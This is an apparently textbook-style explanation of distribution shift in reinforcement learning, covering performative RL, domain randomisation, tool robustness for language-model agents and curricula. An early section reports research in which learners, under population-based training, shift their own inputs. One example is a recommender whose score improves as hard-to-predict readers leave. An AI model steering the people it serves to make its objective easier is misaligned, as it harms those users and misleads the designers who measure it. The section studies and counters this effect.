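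Whether a state is exogenous is often a matter of degree. Evaporation from a reservoir depends on its surface area, so the controller's decisions affect it slightly unless the walls are nearly vertical. A small investor can treat share prices as exogenous, but a fund that trades heavily moves them. Once the agent's influence is large enough to matter, the designer has the opposite problem, because the policy changes the situations it encounters.

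### Learners that shift their own inputs

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but its score can also improve if readers whose clicks are hard to predict stop using it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that a learning algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes near-collisions rarer. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes this kind of shift from goal misgeneralisation, where the original and shifted distributions are both given.

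Krueger and colleagues devised two small tests in which a learner can give up some performance now to get easier inputs later. The learner is meant to be myopic, optimising only for the current step, so it fails if it makes this sacrifice. In the supervised-learning test, it predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one removes the randomness from the other on the next step.

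The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on the current step. But always defecting averages −1/2 a step, while always cooperating averages 0. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should defect, and ordinary gradient-based learners almost always did.

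The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning rates and other settings. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, randomly perturbing the copies' settings. The rewards and the discount factor of 0 were unchanged, but with large populations the learners often failed both tests. The selection step compares learners after several steps of play, when those that cooperated earlier are already benefiting from it.

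Some failures occurred even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that cooperators tend to have higher rewards because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. In support, they found that Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no selection step came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This required a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, without which it always learned to defect.

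Their countermeasure, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next learner there gets any later benefit from the previous one's actions. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except with populations of ten and selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article to a reader increased interest in similar articles among all readers of the same type and changed how likely they were to return. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also shifted the readership and its interests faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it.

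Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift here, and it slowed learning when used without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this setting because the copies start with the same readers but drift apart, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) criticises the method for a different reason, that it does not separate the parts of the state an agent may properly influence from those it should leave alone. The simulation was crude, and its rules made some shift inevitable, so it is poor evidence about the size of the effect in real services. The tests are better evidence for the narrower conclusion that changing the training procedure can alter which inputs a learner brings about while the reward stays the same.

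### When the environment responds to the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies the same feedback in environments that respond to the policy. Both the reward r and the transition probabilities P depend on the policy in use. Pedestrians, for example, may cross the road differently once they know that self-driving cars will stop for them. Because the P in the flow equation then changes with the policy, so does the set of reachable distributions.

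Mandal and colleagues distinguish two aims. A performatively stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, so retraining would not change it. A performatively optimal policy has the highest return when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces.

A stable policy, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged, can differ from the best policy even with a single state. Suppose a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards are 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, with ε a small positive number. Always taking b is stable because both rewards are then 1/2. Setting θ = 1/4 gives the highest average reward, 1/2 + ε/8. But b has a higher reward than a under that policy, so retraining would shift the policy to always taking b, which would bring both rewards back to 1/2.

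The usual practice is repeated retraining: deploy a policy, observe how the environment has changed, find the best policy for the changed environment, and deploy that. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable policy under two conditions. The environment must be insensitive, so that a small change in the occupancy measure causes only a small change in rewards and transitions. The objective must also include a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖², which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions, with

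λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how sensitive the rewards and transitions are. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ would have to exceed about 2 million, and the penalty would far outweigh any ordinary reward. The bound is sufficient but far from necessary. In the grid-world experiments, where other agents could override the learner's moves, λ = 1 was enough for retraining to settle when those agents responded smoothly. Retraining failed to settle when they responded abruptly or when λ was too small.

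If the learner has only samples from the changed environment, the proof also requires that the deployed policy already visits every state and action that the best new policy would use. Otherwise, the data contain no information about the better behaviour.

Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends convergence to environments with a very large number of states that a smaller set of features can describe. Other papers cover environments that adjust gradually, contaminated data and several competing agents. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025), all of this work finds only stable policies.

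Chen and Huang give the first algorithm that provably reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time. It estimates how performance changes by comparing slightly different policies, each in the environment it induces. The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that a regularising term be strong enough to dominate that response, and that every policy visit every state with at least some minimum frequency. The last assumption fails for the mouse in the maze, much as ergodicity does. Estimating by comparison could also be slow outside a simulator, since each comparison means deploying policies and waiting for people to react.

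### What the designer can change

Changing the state in which episodes begin is often the easiest option, and it works best when the state changes slowly. The start state fully determines the position of cheese that stays put for a whole episode, but the ground can become wet or dry as an episode runs. If every episode in the garden began wet, the excess over 20% would halve at each step, so the ground would be wet 36% of the time in episodes of ten steps but only about 22% in episodes of a hundred. Short episodes would preserve more of the intended mix, but the policy would not learn behaviour whose reward arrives after the episode ends.

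In a simulator, the designer can change the transition probabilities directly, but very different probabilities can make a state equally common overall. For example, the ground is wet 60% of the time if dry ground turns wet with probability 0.6 per step and wet ground dries with probability 0.4, and also if the two probabilities are 0.1 and about 0.067. Wet spells last 2.5 steps on average in the first case and 15 in the second, so a robot trained on the short spells may cope badly with the long ones.

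Matching the agent's observations can also mislead designers, because the underlying states may still differ. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees which side it is on through a camera. If the probability falls to 0.3 and someone mirrors the camera, the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, though it now usually starts on the right. Designers should therefore compare the underlying states and transitions as well as the observations.

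Sometimes it is easier to change the environment where the agent will work. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) consider a robot that dirties a rug by pushing boxes over it. The robot demonstrates its routes, a person chooses the rearrangement that prevents the most damage for its cost, and the robot plans again. If the robot can no longer do its job well enough, the person undoes the change. If the rug covers the whole floor, no policy can avoid the damage, and only removing some of the rug can prevent it.

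If the policy is shifting its own inputs in an unwanted way, the designer can train it on fixed data or rotate learners among copies of the environment that stay similar. The designer should also check any outer procedure that selects learners by their later results, because it can restore an incentive that the inner learner lacks. If the system is meant to influence its environment, as the collision alarm is, removing this feedback would defeat its purpose.

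The remaining option is to let the distribution shift and retrain on the new one. This suits an environment that changes only slightly when the policy changes, and the designer can check whether successive policies are getting closer together. If they are not, smaller updates or a stronger penalty may help. Even if the policies converge, a different one might do better once the environment had adapted to it, and the designer may never discover this from data gathered under the current policy.

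## Randomising the training environment: what to vary and how widely

A designer can build the conditions that a policy will face into the training levels when rewards cannot bring them about. This is harder when nobody knows the exact conditions. A real floor's friction, a load's weight and a camera's position all differ somewhat from their values in a simulator. Domain randomisation addresses this by drawing such parameters at random for each episode, so the policy has to perform well over a range of values instead of at a single estimate.

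### The procedure

The method has six steps:

1. List everything that may differ between the simulator and deployment, such as masses, friction, delays, sensor noise, lighting and the positions of objects.
2. Choose a range for each item, using measurements, manufacturers' tolerances or data from the real system. The simplest choice is to make every value in the range equally likely.
3. At the start of each episode, draw a new value for every item and normally keep it until the episode ends.
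4. Train the policy to maximise its average return over these draws.
5. Test it under conditions that training did not include, and on the real system if that is safe.
6. Adjust the ranges. If the policy fails only under conditions outside them, widen them or add the missing item. If it does badly even inside them, narrow them or introduce the variation more gradually.

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained policies for a cart-pole, a motorised cart that swings a hanging pendulum upright by moving along a track. Their first swing-up policy, trained with fixed parameter values, worked in simulation. On the real cart, it changed the motor voltage from −6.5 to +9.1 V in 0.02 seconds, and the cart's plastic wheel broke in less than two seconds.

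They then added a filter to smooth the motor signal and calculated how strongly each model parameter affected the motion. From this they chose three parameters to randomise: the inertia of the motor's shaft and two constants that relate the motor's voltage, speed and torque. For each episode, they drew values from a range around the nominal ones, and they widened this range from zero to ±5% over the first 100 episodes. The resulting policy swung up the real pendulum without any training on the hardware, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. Policies trained without randomisation did not get the real pendulum close to upright.

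Randomisation isn't always necessary. Xu and Tran used an accurate model with fixed parameters to train a separate policy for keeping the pendulum balanced once it was upright, and the policy worked on the real cart straight away.

### Why variation helps

The simplest explanation is coverage. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, describe the aim as making the simulated distribution broad enough to contain the real one, without having to match it:

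supp(p_real) ⊆ supp(p_train)

Here supp(p), the support of the distribution p, is the set of situations to which p gives positive probability. If training covered friction values from 0.4 to 0.8 and the real friction is 0.6, the real robot is another draw from the training distribution. Kirk and colleagues rank this kind of shift, a new value inside the training range, as the easiest.

Randomisation also removes misleading clues. Suppose a robot has to pull the correct one of four labelled levers, and in every simulated episode that lever has a red sticker. A policy that goes for the sticker gets as much reward as one that reads the labels. If each episode puts the sticker on a random lever, the sticker policy succeeds only a quarter of the time, so training favours reading the labels. But this works only for clues the designer thinks to vary. In the CoinRun training levels, for example,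 the coin's position never varied.

Memory helps when a policy can't observe a parameter that affects the task. Suppose a robot pushes boxes across a floor that is equally likely to be slippery or rough, and its camera can't show which. A gentle push works only on the slippery floor and a hard push only on the rough one. Without memory, any policy succeeds on half its pushes on average. A policy that remembers its first push and the result can tell which floor it is on and get every later push right, so it averages 9.5 successes over ten pushes instead of 5.

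For this reason, *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) defines the best policy under randomisation as the best among those that can use the whole history of the episode. A policy can infer a parameter from that history only if the parameter stays fixed for a while. If the floor changed after every push, the result of one push would not help predict the result of the next.

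### From early experiments to current robot training

In 2017, Tobin and colleagues randomised textures, lighting and camera parameters in simulated images, and neural networks trained on those images could then be used to grasp real objects. Peng and colleagues extended the idea in 2018 to physical properties such as mass and friction. In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice of how widely to randomise when training a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube.

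Robot training now often starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Real demonstrations are expensive, so developers generate many simulated ones, train the model to imitate them, and sometimes continue with reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues write that domain randomisation is still the basic method for zero-shot transfer, and that developers usually vary many factors at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them help.

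### How wide the ranges should be

A range that is too narrow leaves the policy unprepared. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies in the robot simulator Gazebo to balance an inverted pendulum on a small four-rotor aircraft. They trained one with fixed parameters. For the other, they multiplied the mass, inertia and motor response times by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which they redrew every ten episodes.

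| | Reward in training | Reward on 1,000 randomised test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 428 | 440 |
| Randomised parameters | 398 | 643 |

The randomised policy earned 7% less reward in training but 46% more in the test. The two policies trained under different conditions, so the test is the fairer comparison. The test took place in simulation, so it is evidence of robustness to these parameters but not of transfer to a real aircraft. Rewards in individual episodes varied widely around both averages.

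If the ranges are too wide, a policy that cannot work out the current parameters has to choose actions that are acceptable across the whole range, such as moving slowly enough for the most slippery floor. Wide ranges also reduce the share of training episodes that are useful. Suppose the real value of each parameter lies in the middle half of its range, and only draws from that half are useful practice. Then one episode in four is useful when two parameters vary, but only one in 1,024 when ten do.

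Xu and Tran ran into this problem with the cart-pole. They also trained policies with either four or all of the physical parameters varying by up to 10%, and none of these worked on the real cart. The settings differ in several ways, including the number of parameters, the width of the ranges and how gradually the variation increased, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Xu and Tran treat it as limited evidence.

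Their results also show that average reward can be a poor guide to whether a range is too wide. A policy trained with four parameters varying by the full 10% from the start never got the pendulum upright in 300 simulated tests. Yet without added noise its average reward was about −915, higher than the −1,329 of a policy trained with the same variation introduced gradually, which succeeded every time.

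With automatic domain randomisation, the method OpenAI used for its Rubik's Cube hand, the designer doesn't have to guess how wide to make each range. Each range begins at a single value, and the training program regularly tests the policy at the edges of the current ranges. It moves an edge outwards if the policy does well there and inwards if the policy does badly. The policy therefore gets easier conditions first, as in a curriculum. Because the ranges are adjusted to what the policy can handle in simulation, the designer still has to check whether they include the real robot's values.

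### What theory adds

The loss from training in simulation is the policy's regret on the real system. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved upper limits on this regret when training draws uniformly from M candidate simulators. Fickinger and colleagues give the limits in partly tightened form, for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting:

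- O(M³ log(MH)) if any two simulators are different enough for the policy to tell them apart
- O(√(M³ H log(MH))) if they may be almost alike

The O notation leaves out constant factors. In the first case, the limit grows only logarithmically with episode length, because a policy with memory can use some early steps to work out which simulator it is in and then act accordingly.

As a rough illustration with the constants set to 1, the first limit on regret is about 80 out of a possible 10,000 for two distinguishable simulators and 10,000 steps. With ten simulators it is about 11,500, which is more than the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. This is a theoretical reason not to add candidate simulators carelessly, though a worst-case limit does not show that wider ranges usually do worse.

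The proof assumes that one of the candidates matches the real system exactly and that training finds the policy with the highest average return. Xu and Tran note that the limits they know of also require a finite set of actions or stronger restrictions, but their motor's voltage can take any value in an interval.

Uniform randomisation ignores any data already available from the real system. Fickinger and colleagues study an alternative, offline domain randomisation, which fits the distribution of parameters to such data before training. The data are N recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The designer looks for the normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

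maximise over μ and Σ: Σᵢ log E_{θ∼N(μ,Σ)} [ P_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the recorded transitions, and P_θ is the simulator's transition probability with parameters θ. Training then draws simulator parameters from the fitted distribution. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the distribution's mean converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

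Their main assumptions are these:

- Some setting of the simulator reproduces the real system.
- Transition probabilities change continuously with the parameters, and the designer searches a bounded region.
- Every candidate distribution gives each recorded transition at least some minimum probability. A weaker condition on very unlikely transitions is enough for one version of the result.
- The data include situations that reveal the parameters.

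The last assumption is easy to violate. If the robot never lifted anything while recording, its data don't show how its arm behaves under load. The fit then converges to a set of distributions that explain the data equally well, so the right one can't be identified from the data.

The theorems concern the estimated parameters and do not prove that the resulting policy has less regret. The evidence for lower regret is experimental. Fickinger and colleagues cite DROPO, a 2023 method of this kind, which transferred better than uniform randomisation on standard benchmarks. A fitted distribution can also become too narrow for a robot that changes over time. If all the data come from a new machine, the distribution may narrow around values that no longer hold once the joints have worn.

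### Choosing what to vary

Jin and colleagues compared five factors in more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. The tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and handling two bottles. For each setting they generated 100 simulated demonstrations per task and trained a vision-language-action model to imitate them. This part of the study used supervised learning, so it tests the choice of training situations without the effects of reinforcement learning. The averages over the five tasks are:

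| What varied in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the table height and camera position helped more than any change of appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation makes the model connect what it sees more closely with how it moves. If the table is always at the same height, the model can learn a fixed reaching motion and barely use the camera to judge distance.

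The ranking of the factors depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose. The variety in a set of textures and the width of a range of table heights can't be measured in the same unit, and a larger set of textures might have helped more. Still, the result is a good reason for robot designers to start with geometry, especially since new textures are easier to add and therefore tempting to try first.

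How often the parameters changed also mattered. Redrawing the camera position at every simulation step instead of once per episode raised average success on the real robot from 20.8% to 26.7%. Doing the same for background textures raised it from 15.4% to 21.0%, and for lighting from 12.9% to 13.7%. Jin and colleagues kept table height and irrelevant objects fixed within each episode, because changing them would have disrupted the task. Their model had no memory and chose each action from the current image and instruction alone, so it did not need the scene's appearance to stay constant between steps. A policy that has to infer friction from its earlier movements might well do worse if friction changed at every step.

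In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the training of a modified model. The model succeeded in 5.6% of real trials after imitation alone, 33.4% after reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator, and 42.8% after reinforcement learning with randomisation. Randomisation added 9.4 percentage points, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning without it. On the hammer task, the best model succeeded in 72% of simulated tests with unfamiliar conditions but only 16% of real trials. The simulator must have differed from reality in some way that the five factors did not cover.

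Xu and Tran had a stable laboratory and an accurate model, so they wanted some variation without changing the system much. They therefore chose parameters with only a low to moderate effect on the motion. A robot that has to work at many different tables, however, needs practice with the differences that affect its movements most.

### When training without noise does better

Matching the training conditions to the test conditions does not always give the best policy. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, using small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. Before each game they added random noise to the transition probabilities, so that normally impossible moves sometimes happened. They then compared an agent trained in this noisy game with one trained in the original, testing both in the noisy game.

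In many of the 60 variations, the agent trained without noise did better. The same happened with some changes that were easier to interpret. For example, Pac-Man agents trained against randomly moving ghosts beat agents trained against teleporting ghosts, even when both were tested against teleporting ghosts. The results were averages over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 games.

The difference must come from what the agents managed to learn in 1,000 games, because the best policy for the noisy game is by definition at least as good there as any other, including those learned without noise. Noise makes it harder to see which action caused a reward, so an agent may learn the basics faster without it.

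Bono and colleagues found that when both agents had tried mostly the same actions in the same states, the agent trained without noise usually did as well or better. When their experience differed a lot, as on one of the Pac-Man maps, the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better. Noise-free training therefore seems risky when the noise leads to situations that never arise without it.

Most of these agents stored a separate value for every state and action, and Bono and colleagues leave open how far the effect extends to large neural networks. As a simple precaution, a designer can train one policy without randomisation and test it in the same way. If it outperforms the randomised policy, the variation may be too strong or may have come too early in training.

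### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A language-model agent may train on a few kinds of task and then have to handle many others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked which training environments do the least damage to performance elsewhere. They used four environments that agents interact with through text:

- WebShop, an online shop in which the agent has to find a product that matches a request
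- Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes a box to a target on a grid without getting it stuck
- ALFWorld, a simulated home with tasks such as putting two knives in a drawer
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with longer tasks and more possible actions

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting models from it. The "shop start" was briefly trained by reinforcement learning in WebShop. The "demonstration start" learned to imitate expert solutions in SciWorld and the shop start's attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained each starting model by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in the others, repeating every experiment three times.

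The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Figures with a plus sign are percentage-point gains in the training environment.

| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop start | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Shop start | ALFWorld | +47.2 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Shop start | WebShop | 10.8 | +23.6 | 12.8 | – |
| Shop start | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | +36.0 | – |
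| Demonstration start | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Demonstration start | ALFWorld | +60.6 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Demonstration start | WebShop | 17.0 | +28.7 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Demonstration start | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | +35.7 | 13.0 |
| Demonstration start | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | +20.2 |

Training always improved results in its own environment, but 16 of the 18 results in other environments were below the starting model's, and the other two were barely above it. Better transfer here therefore mostly means a smaller drop. With the demonstration start, the average score in the other three environments fell by 2.2 points after training in SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld.

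Realism did not explain this order. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, left the model better at SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

Liu and colleagues identified two properties that fitted better. The first is the amount of information in each state, which they measured by its average length in characters. The second is the difficulty of planning, which they measured by the average number of steps the demonstration start took per attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. To compare environments, they ranked the trained models in each unfamiliar environment and added up each model's ranks, so a lower total is better and 3 is the best possible.

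| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two best environments score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop needs little planning and ALFWorld has short states. Neither measure alone ranks the environments correctly, since WebShop did worse than SciWorld despite having longer states, and ALFWorld did worse than WebShop despite having longer attempts.

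The measure of planning is also doubtful. The demonstration-start model fails about 86% of Sokoban tasks, and those failures alone would account for about 43 of the 44 steps. The Sokoban figure therefore mainly reflects how often the model fails, which can happen for reasons unrelated to planning. In addition, ALFWorld's "medium" figure is only 1.5 steps below SciWorld's "high" one.

How much a model learns probably also affects how much it forgets, though it isn't the whole explanation. ALFWorld produced the largest gain and SciWorld the smallest, so the SciWorld model may have forgotten less because it learned less. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained for longer in Sokoban and SciWorld. The gain in Sokoban rose to about 68 points, more than ALFWorld's, and Sokoban and SciWorld still ranked above the other two environments. But their lead shrank. For example, the SciWorld model's success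 in ALFWorld fell from 19.8% to 16.9%, about the same as the WebShop model's.

### Adding irrelevant text

Four environments are too few to separate these explanations, so Liu and colleagues changed one property directly. They applied domain randomisation to text by adding irrelevant details to the states, leaving the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. The added text described extra household objects in ALFWorld, gave advertisements and trivial product details in WebShop, and listed unreachable objects outside the grid in Sokoban.

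Success in the training environment changed little, but combined success in the other environments rose in all six comparisons. With the demonstration start, the relative gain was 7.0% after training in ALFWorld, 33.4% after WebShop and 5.7% after Sokoban. With the shop start, the gains calculated from the paper's success rates are about 20%, 22% and 30%, respectively. The paper reports larger gains of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, which do not match those rates.

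Despite these gains from the added text, 14 of the 15 results in unfamiliar environments were still below the starting model's. The exception was the success rate in ALFWorld after training in WebShop, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8%.

Liu and colleagues take the experiment as proof that richer states cause better transfer. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant text helps, but the text made states both longer and more variable. The benefit may come from learning to ignore things that change at random, as with the red sticker, rather than from length. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every state would help distinguish these explanations.

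Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the amount of text until success in the training environment drops noticeably. When they used the demonstration start, they added text to only half of the attempts, which helped keep the task learnable.

Two choices outside the environment had effects at least as large. Imitating examples before reinforcement learning protected performance in the environments those examples covered. Training in Sokoban reduced WebShop success by 56% relative to the shop start but by only 11% relative to the demonstration start. The examples did not include Sokoban, and the demonstration start lost more of its Sokoban ability when it trained in other environments.

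Written reasoning also improved transfer. After training in ALFWorld from the demonstration start, the model solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned step by step before acting, and 1.0% if it trained and acted without that reasoning. A designer who wants broad ability should therefore check these settings before building new environments.

Liu and colleagues call their evidence on the two properties indicative, not conclusive. It comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, and they looked for the properties after seeing the results. With the shop start, Sokoban's lead rests on a single comparison, its 20.5% against WebShop's 10.8% in ALFWorld. The findings can help a team decide which environments to try first, but the team would need to repeat the transfer test on its own tasks.

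### Unreliable tools

Language-model agents also face variation within a familiar kind of task. They act by calling tools, such as a search function or a booking system, and real tools are less tidy than those in training. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 kinds of disturbance, each linked to a documented problem in real software or an earlier study. It applied these disturbances to 199 tasks, producing 3,522 disturbed versions, and tested 21 models.

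They also tried randomisation as a remedy. They took an existing recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model to use tools by reinforcement learning and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones. These covered 16 of the 22 disturbances, leaving out the six that occur after a tool call. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under each group of disturbances.

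| What changes | Examples | Loss across models | 3B model, clean training | 3B model, disturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text the model reads | Typing errors, reworded requests | Under 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| The tools on offer | Two tools with the same name | Mostly 10–20 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Information for choosing a tool | Misleading names, costs or response times | About 40 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
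| What happens after a call | Time-outs, rate limits, server errors | About 30 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Typing errors, probably the first disturbance a designer would think of adding, had little effect on the models. The models did much worse when a tool's name suggested speed or economy but its description listed a higher cost. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 51 points when given misleading information, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 43.

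Training on disturbed examples raised the small model's accuracy on disturbed tasks from 40.4% to 46.3%, and its accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same. A version trained on a roughly even mix of clean and disturbed examples reached 46.1% on disturbed tasks. Neither version improved at choosing between tools with the same name, even though the training examples included that problem. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to learn to do this.

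The improvement after failed calls is more surprising, because training contained no such failures. After clean training, the model failed 808 of these tests, and in 47% of those it gave up without making another call. After disturbed training, it failed 702 and gave up in 34% of them. It therefore gave up about 140 fewer times but made about 30 more wrong calls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent, which helps with failures of many kinds.

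They also measured how much this kind of transfer helps. A model trained only on disturbed text and disturbed sets of tools correctly answered 23.0% of the tasks that contained misleading information, against 18.8% after clean training. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised this to 30.3%. Training only on the other disturbances therefore gave a little over a third of the gain from including misleading information, so it is still worth listing the likely disturbances and including them in training.

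All the tasks required only a single exchange with the user, and the error always came at the first tool call. In a longer task, an agent may have more chances to recover from a mistake, but also more chances to build on it. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, so the losses may be quite different for current frontier models.

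## Ordering tasks by difficulty: curricula

In simulation, Xu and Tran's cart-pole policies coped with wide variation only if training introduced it gradually. A training distribution that changes over time is a curriculum. Most curricula go from easier levels to harder ones. It is hard to tell whether the order itself helps, because many curricula also change how much of each kind of level the policy trains on.

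### Order and mix

Suppose a designer has five grades of difficulty. Spending a fifth of the run on each grade, easiest first, gives the same total mix as drawing evenly from all five throughout, but in a different order. Another common schedule starts with the easiest grade and adds the next one at each stage. If the stages are equally long and each draws evenly from the grades added so far, the easiest grade makes up 46% of the run and the hardest only 4%. If this schedule does better or worse than an even mix, the cause may be the order or the extra easy practice.

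Rules that respond to the learner's progress usually change both the total mix of levels and their order. For example, dropping levels once the policy has mastered them shifts the mix towards harder levels and puts the easy ones early in the run.

### When the agent never reaches the reward

The order of tasks can matter a lot when reward is sparse. Suppose a robot must choose the right one of four actions ten times in a row, any mistake ends the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end. A policy that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it almost never has a success to learn from. If the robot starts one step from the goal instead, it succeeds once in four attempts. Once it has learned that step, the designer can move the start back by one. The robot then has only one new action to discover, so its chance of success is again about one in four. Ten such stages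 bring it to the original starting point without a long search.

Florensa and colleagues introduced the reverse curriculum for robots in 2017. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) describes it as starting the agent near the goal and then increasingly far from it. The tasks still go from easy to hard, and "reverse" refers to the start moving backwards along the route. The method needs an example of a finished task and a simulator that can begin an episode in any chosen state. In a version for language models, the model starts from a late point in a worked solution and has to complete the rest.

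For legged robots, designers can order the terrain by difficulty instead. Rudin and colleagues published a rule in 2021 that gives each simulated robot its own terrain level. A robot moves up a level when it walks off the edge of its patch of ground, and down when it covers less than half the distance it would cover at its commanded speed. Robots that complete the hardest level move to a randomly chosen one, so training still includes easier ground and the policy is less likely to forget how to walk on it.

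### Why some tasks teach nothing

Language models face the same problem as the robot when a task is so hard that every attempt fails. The usual training formula compares attempts within a group, so it scores them all at zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues derive this result for pass-or-fail rewards in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

Suppose m of G attempts at a task succeed, with reward 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is m/G, and the standard deviation is √(m(G − m))/G. The resulting scores, known as advantages, are:

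- each success: √((G − m)/m)
- each failure: −√(m/(G − m))

With one success in eight attempts, the success scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight have the same result, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (In practice, programmers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The training update adds up, over the attempts, each advantage times the change in the network's weights that would make that attempt more likely:

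Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) = 0 when all the advantages Aᵢ are zero

Here x is the task and yᵢ is the text of attempt i. The rewards for this task have no effect on the weights, though other terms in the training objective may still change them.

A task can therefore teach the model something only if its group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

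1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt fails and the chance that every attempt succeeds. For two attempts, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p). The quantity p(1 − p) is the task's learnability, which is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward and is highest when p is one half. Rutherford and colleagues use it instead of estimates of regret to choose training levels.

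| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 8% | 47% |

More attempts can make a hard task useful for training, but they require more compute. Learnability is also an imperfect guide because it gives the same score to a task that the model solves 5% of the time and one that it solves 95% of the time, although the harder task leaves far more room for improvement.

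### Filtering by success rate

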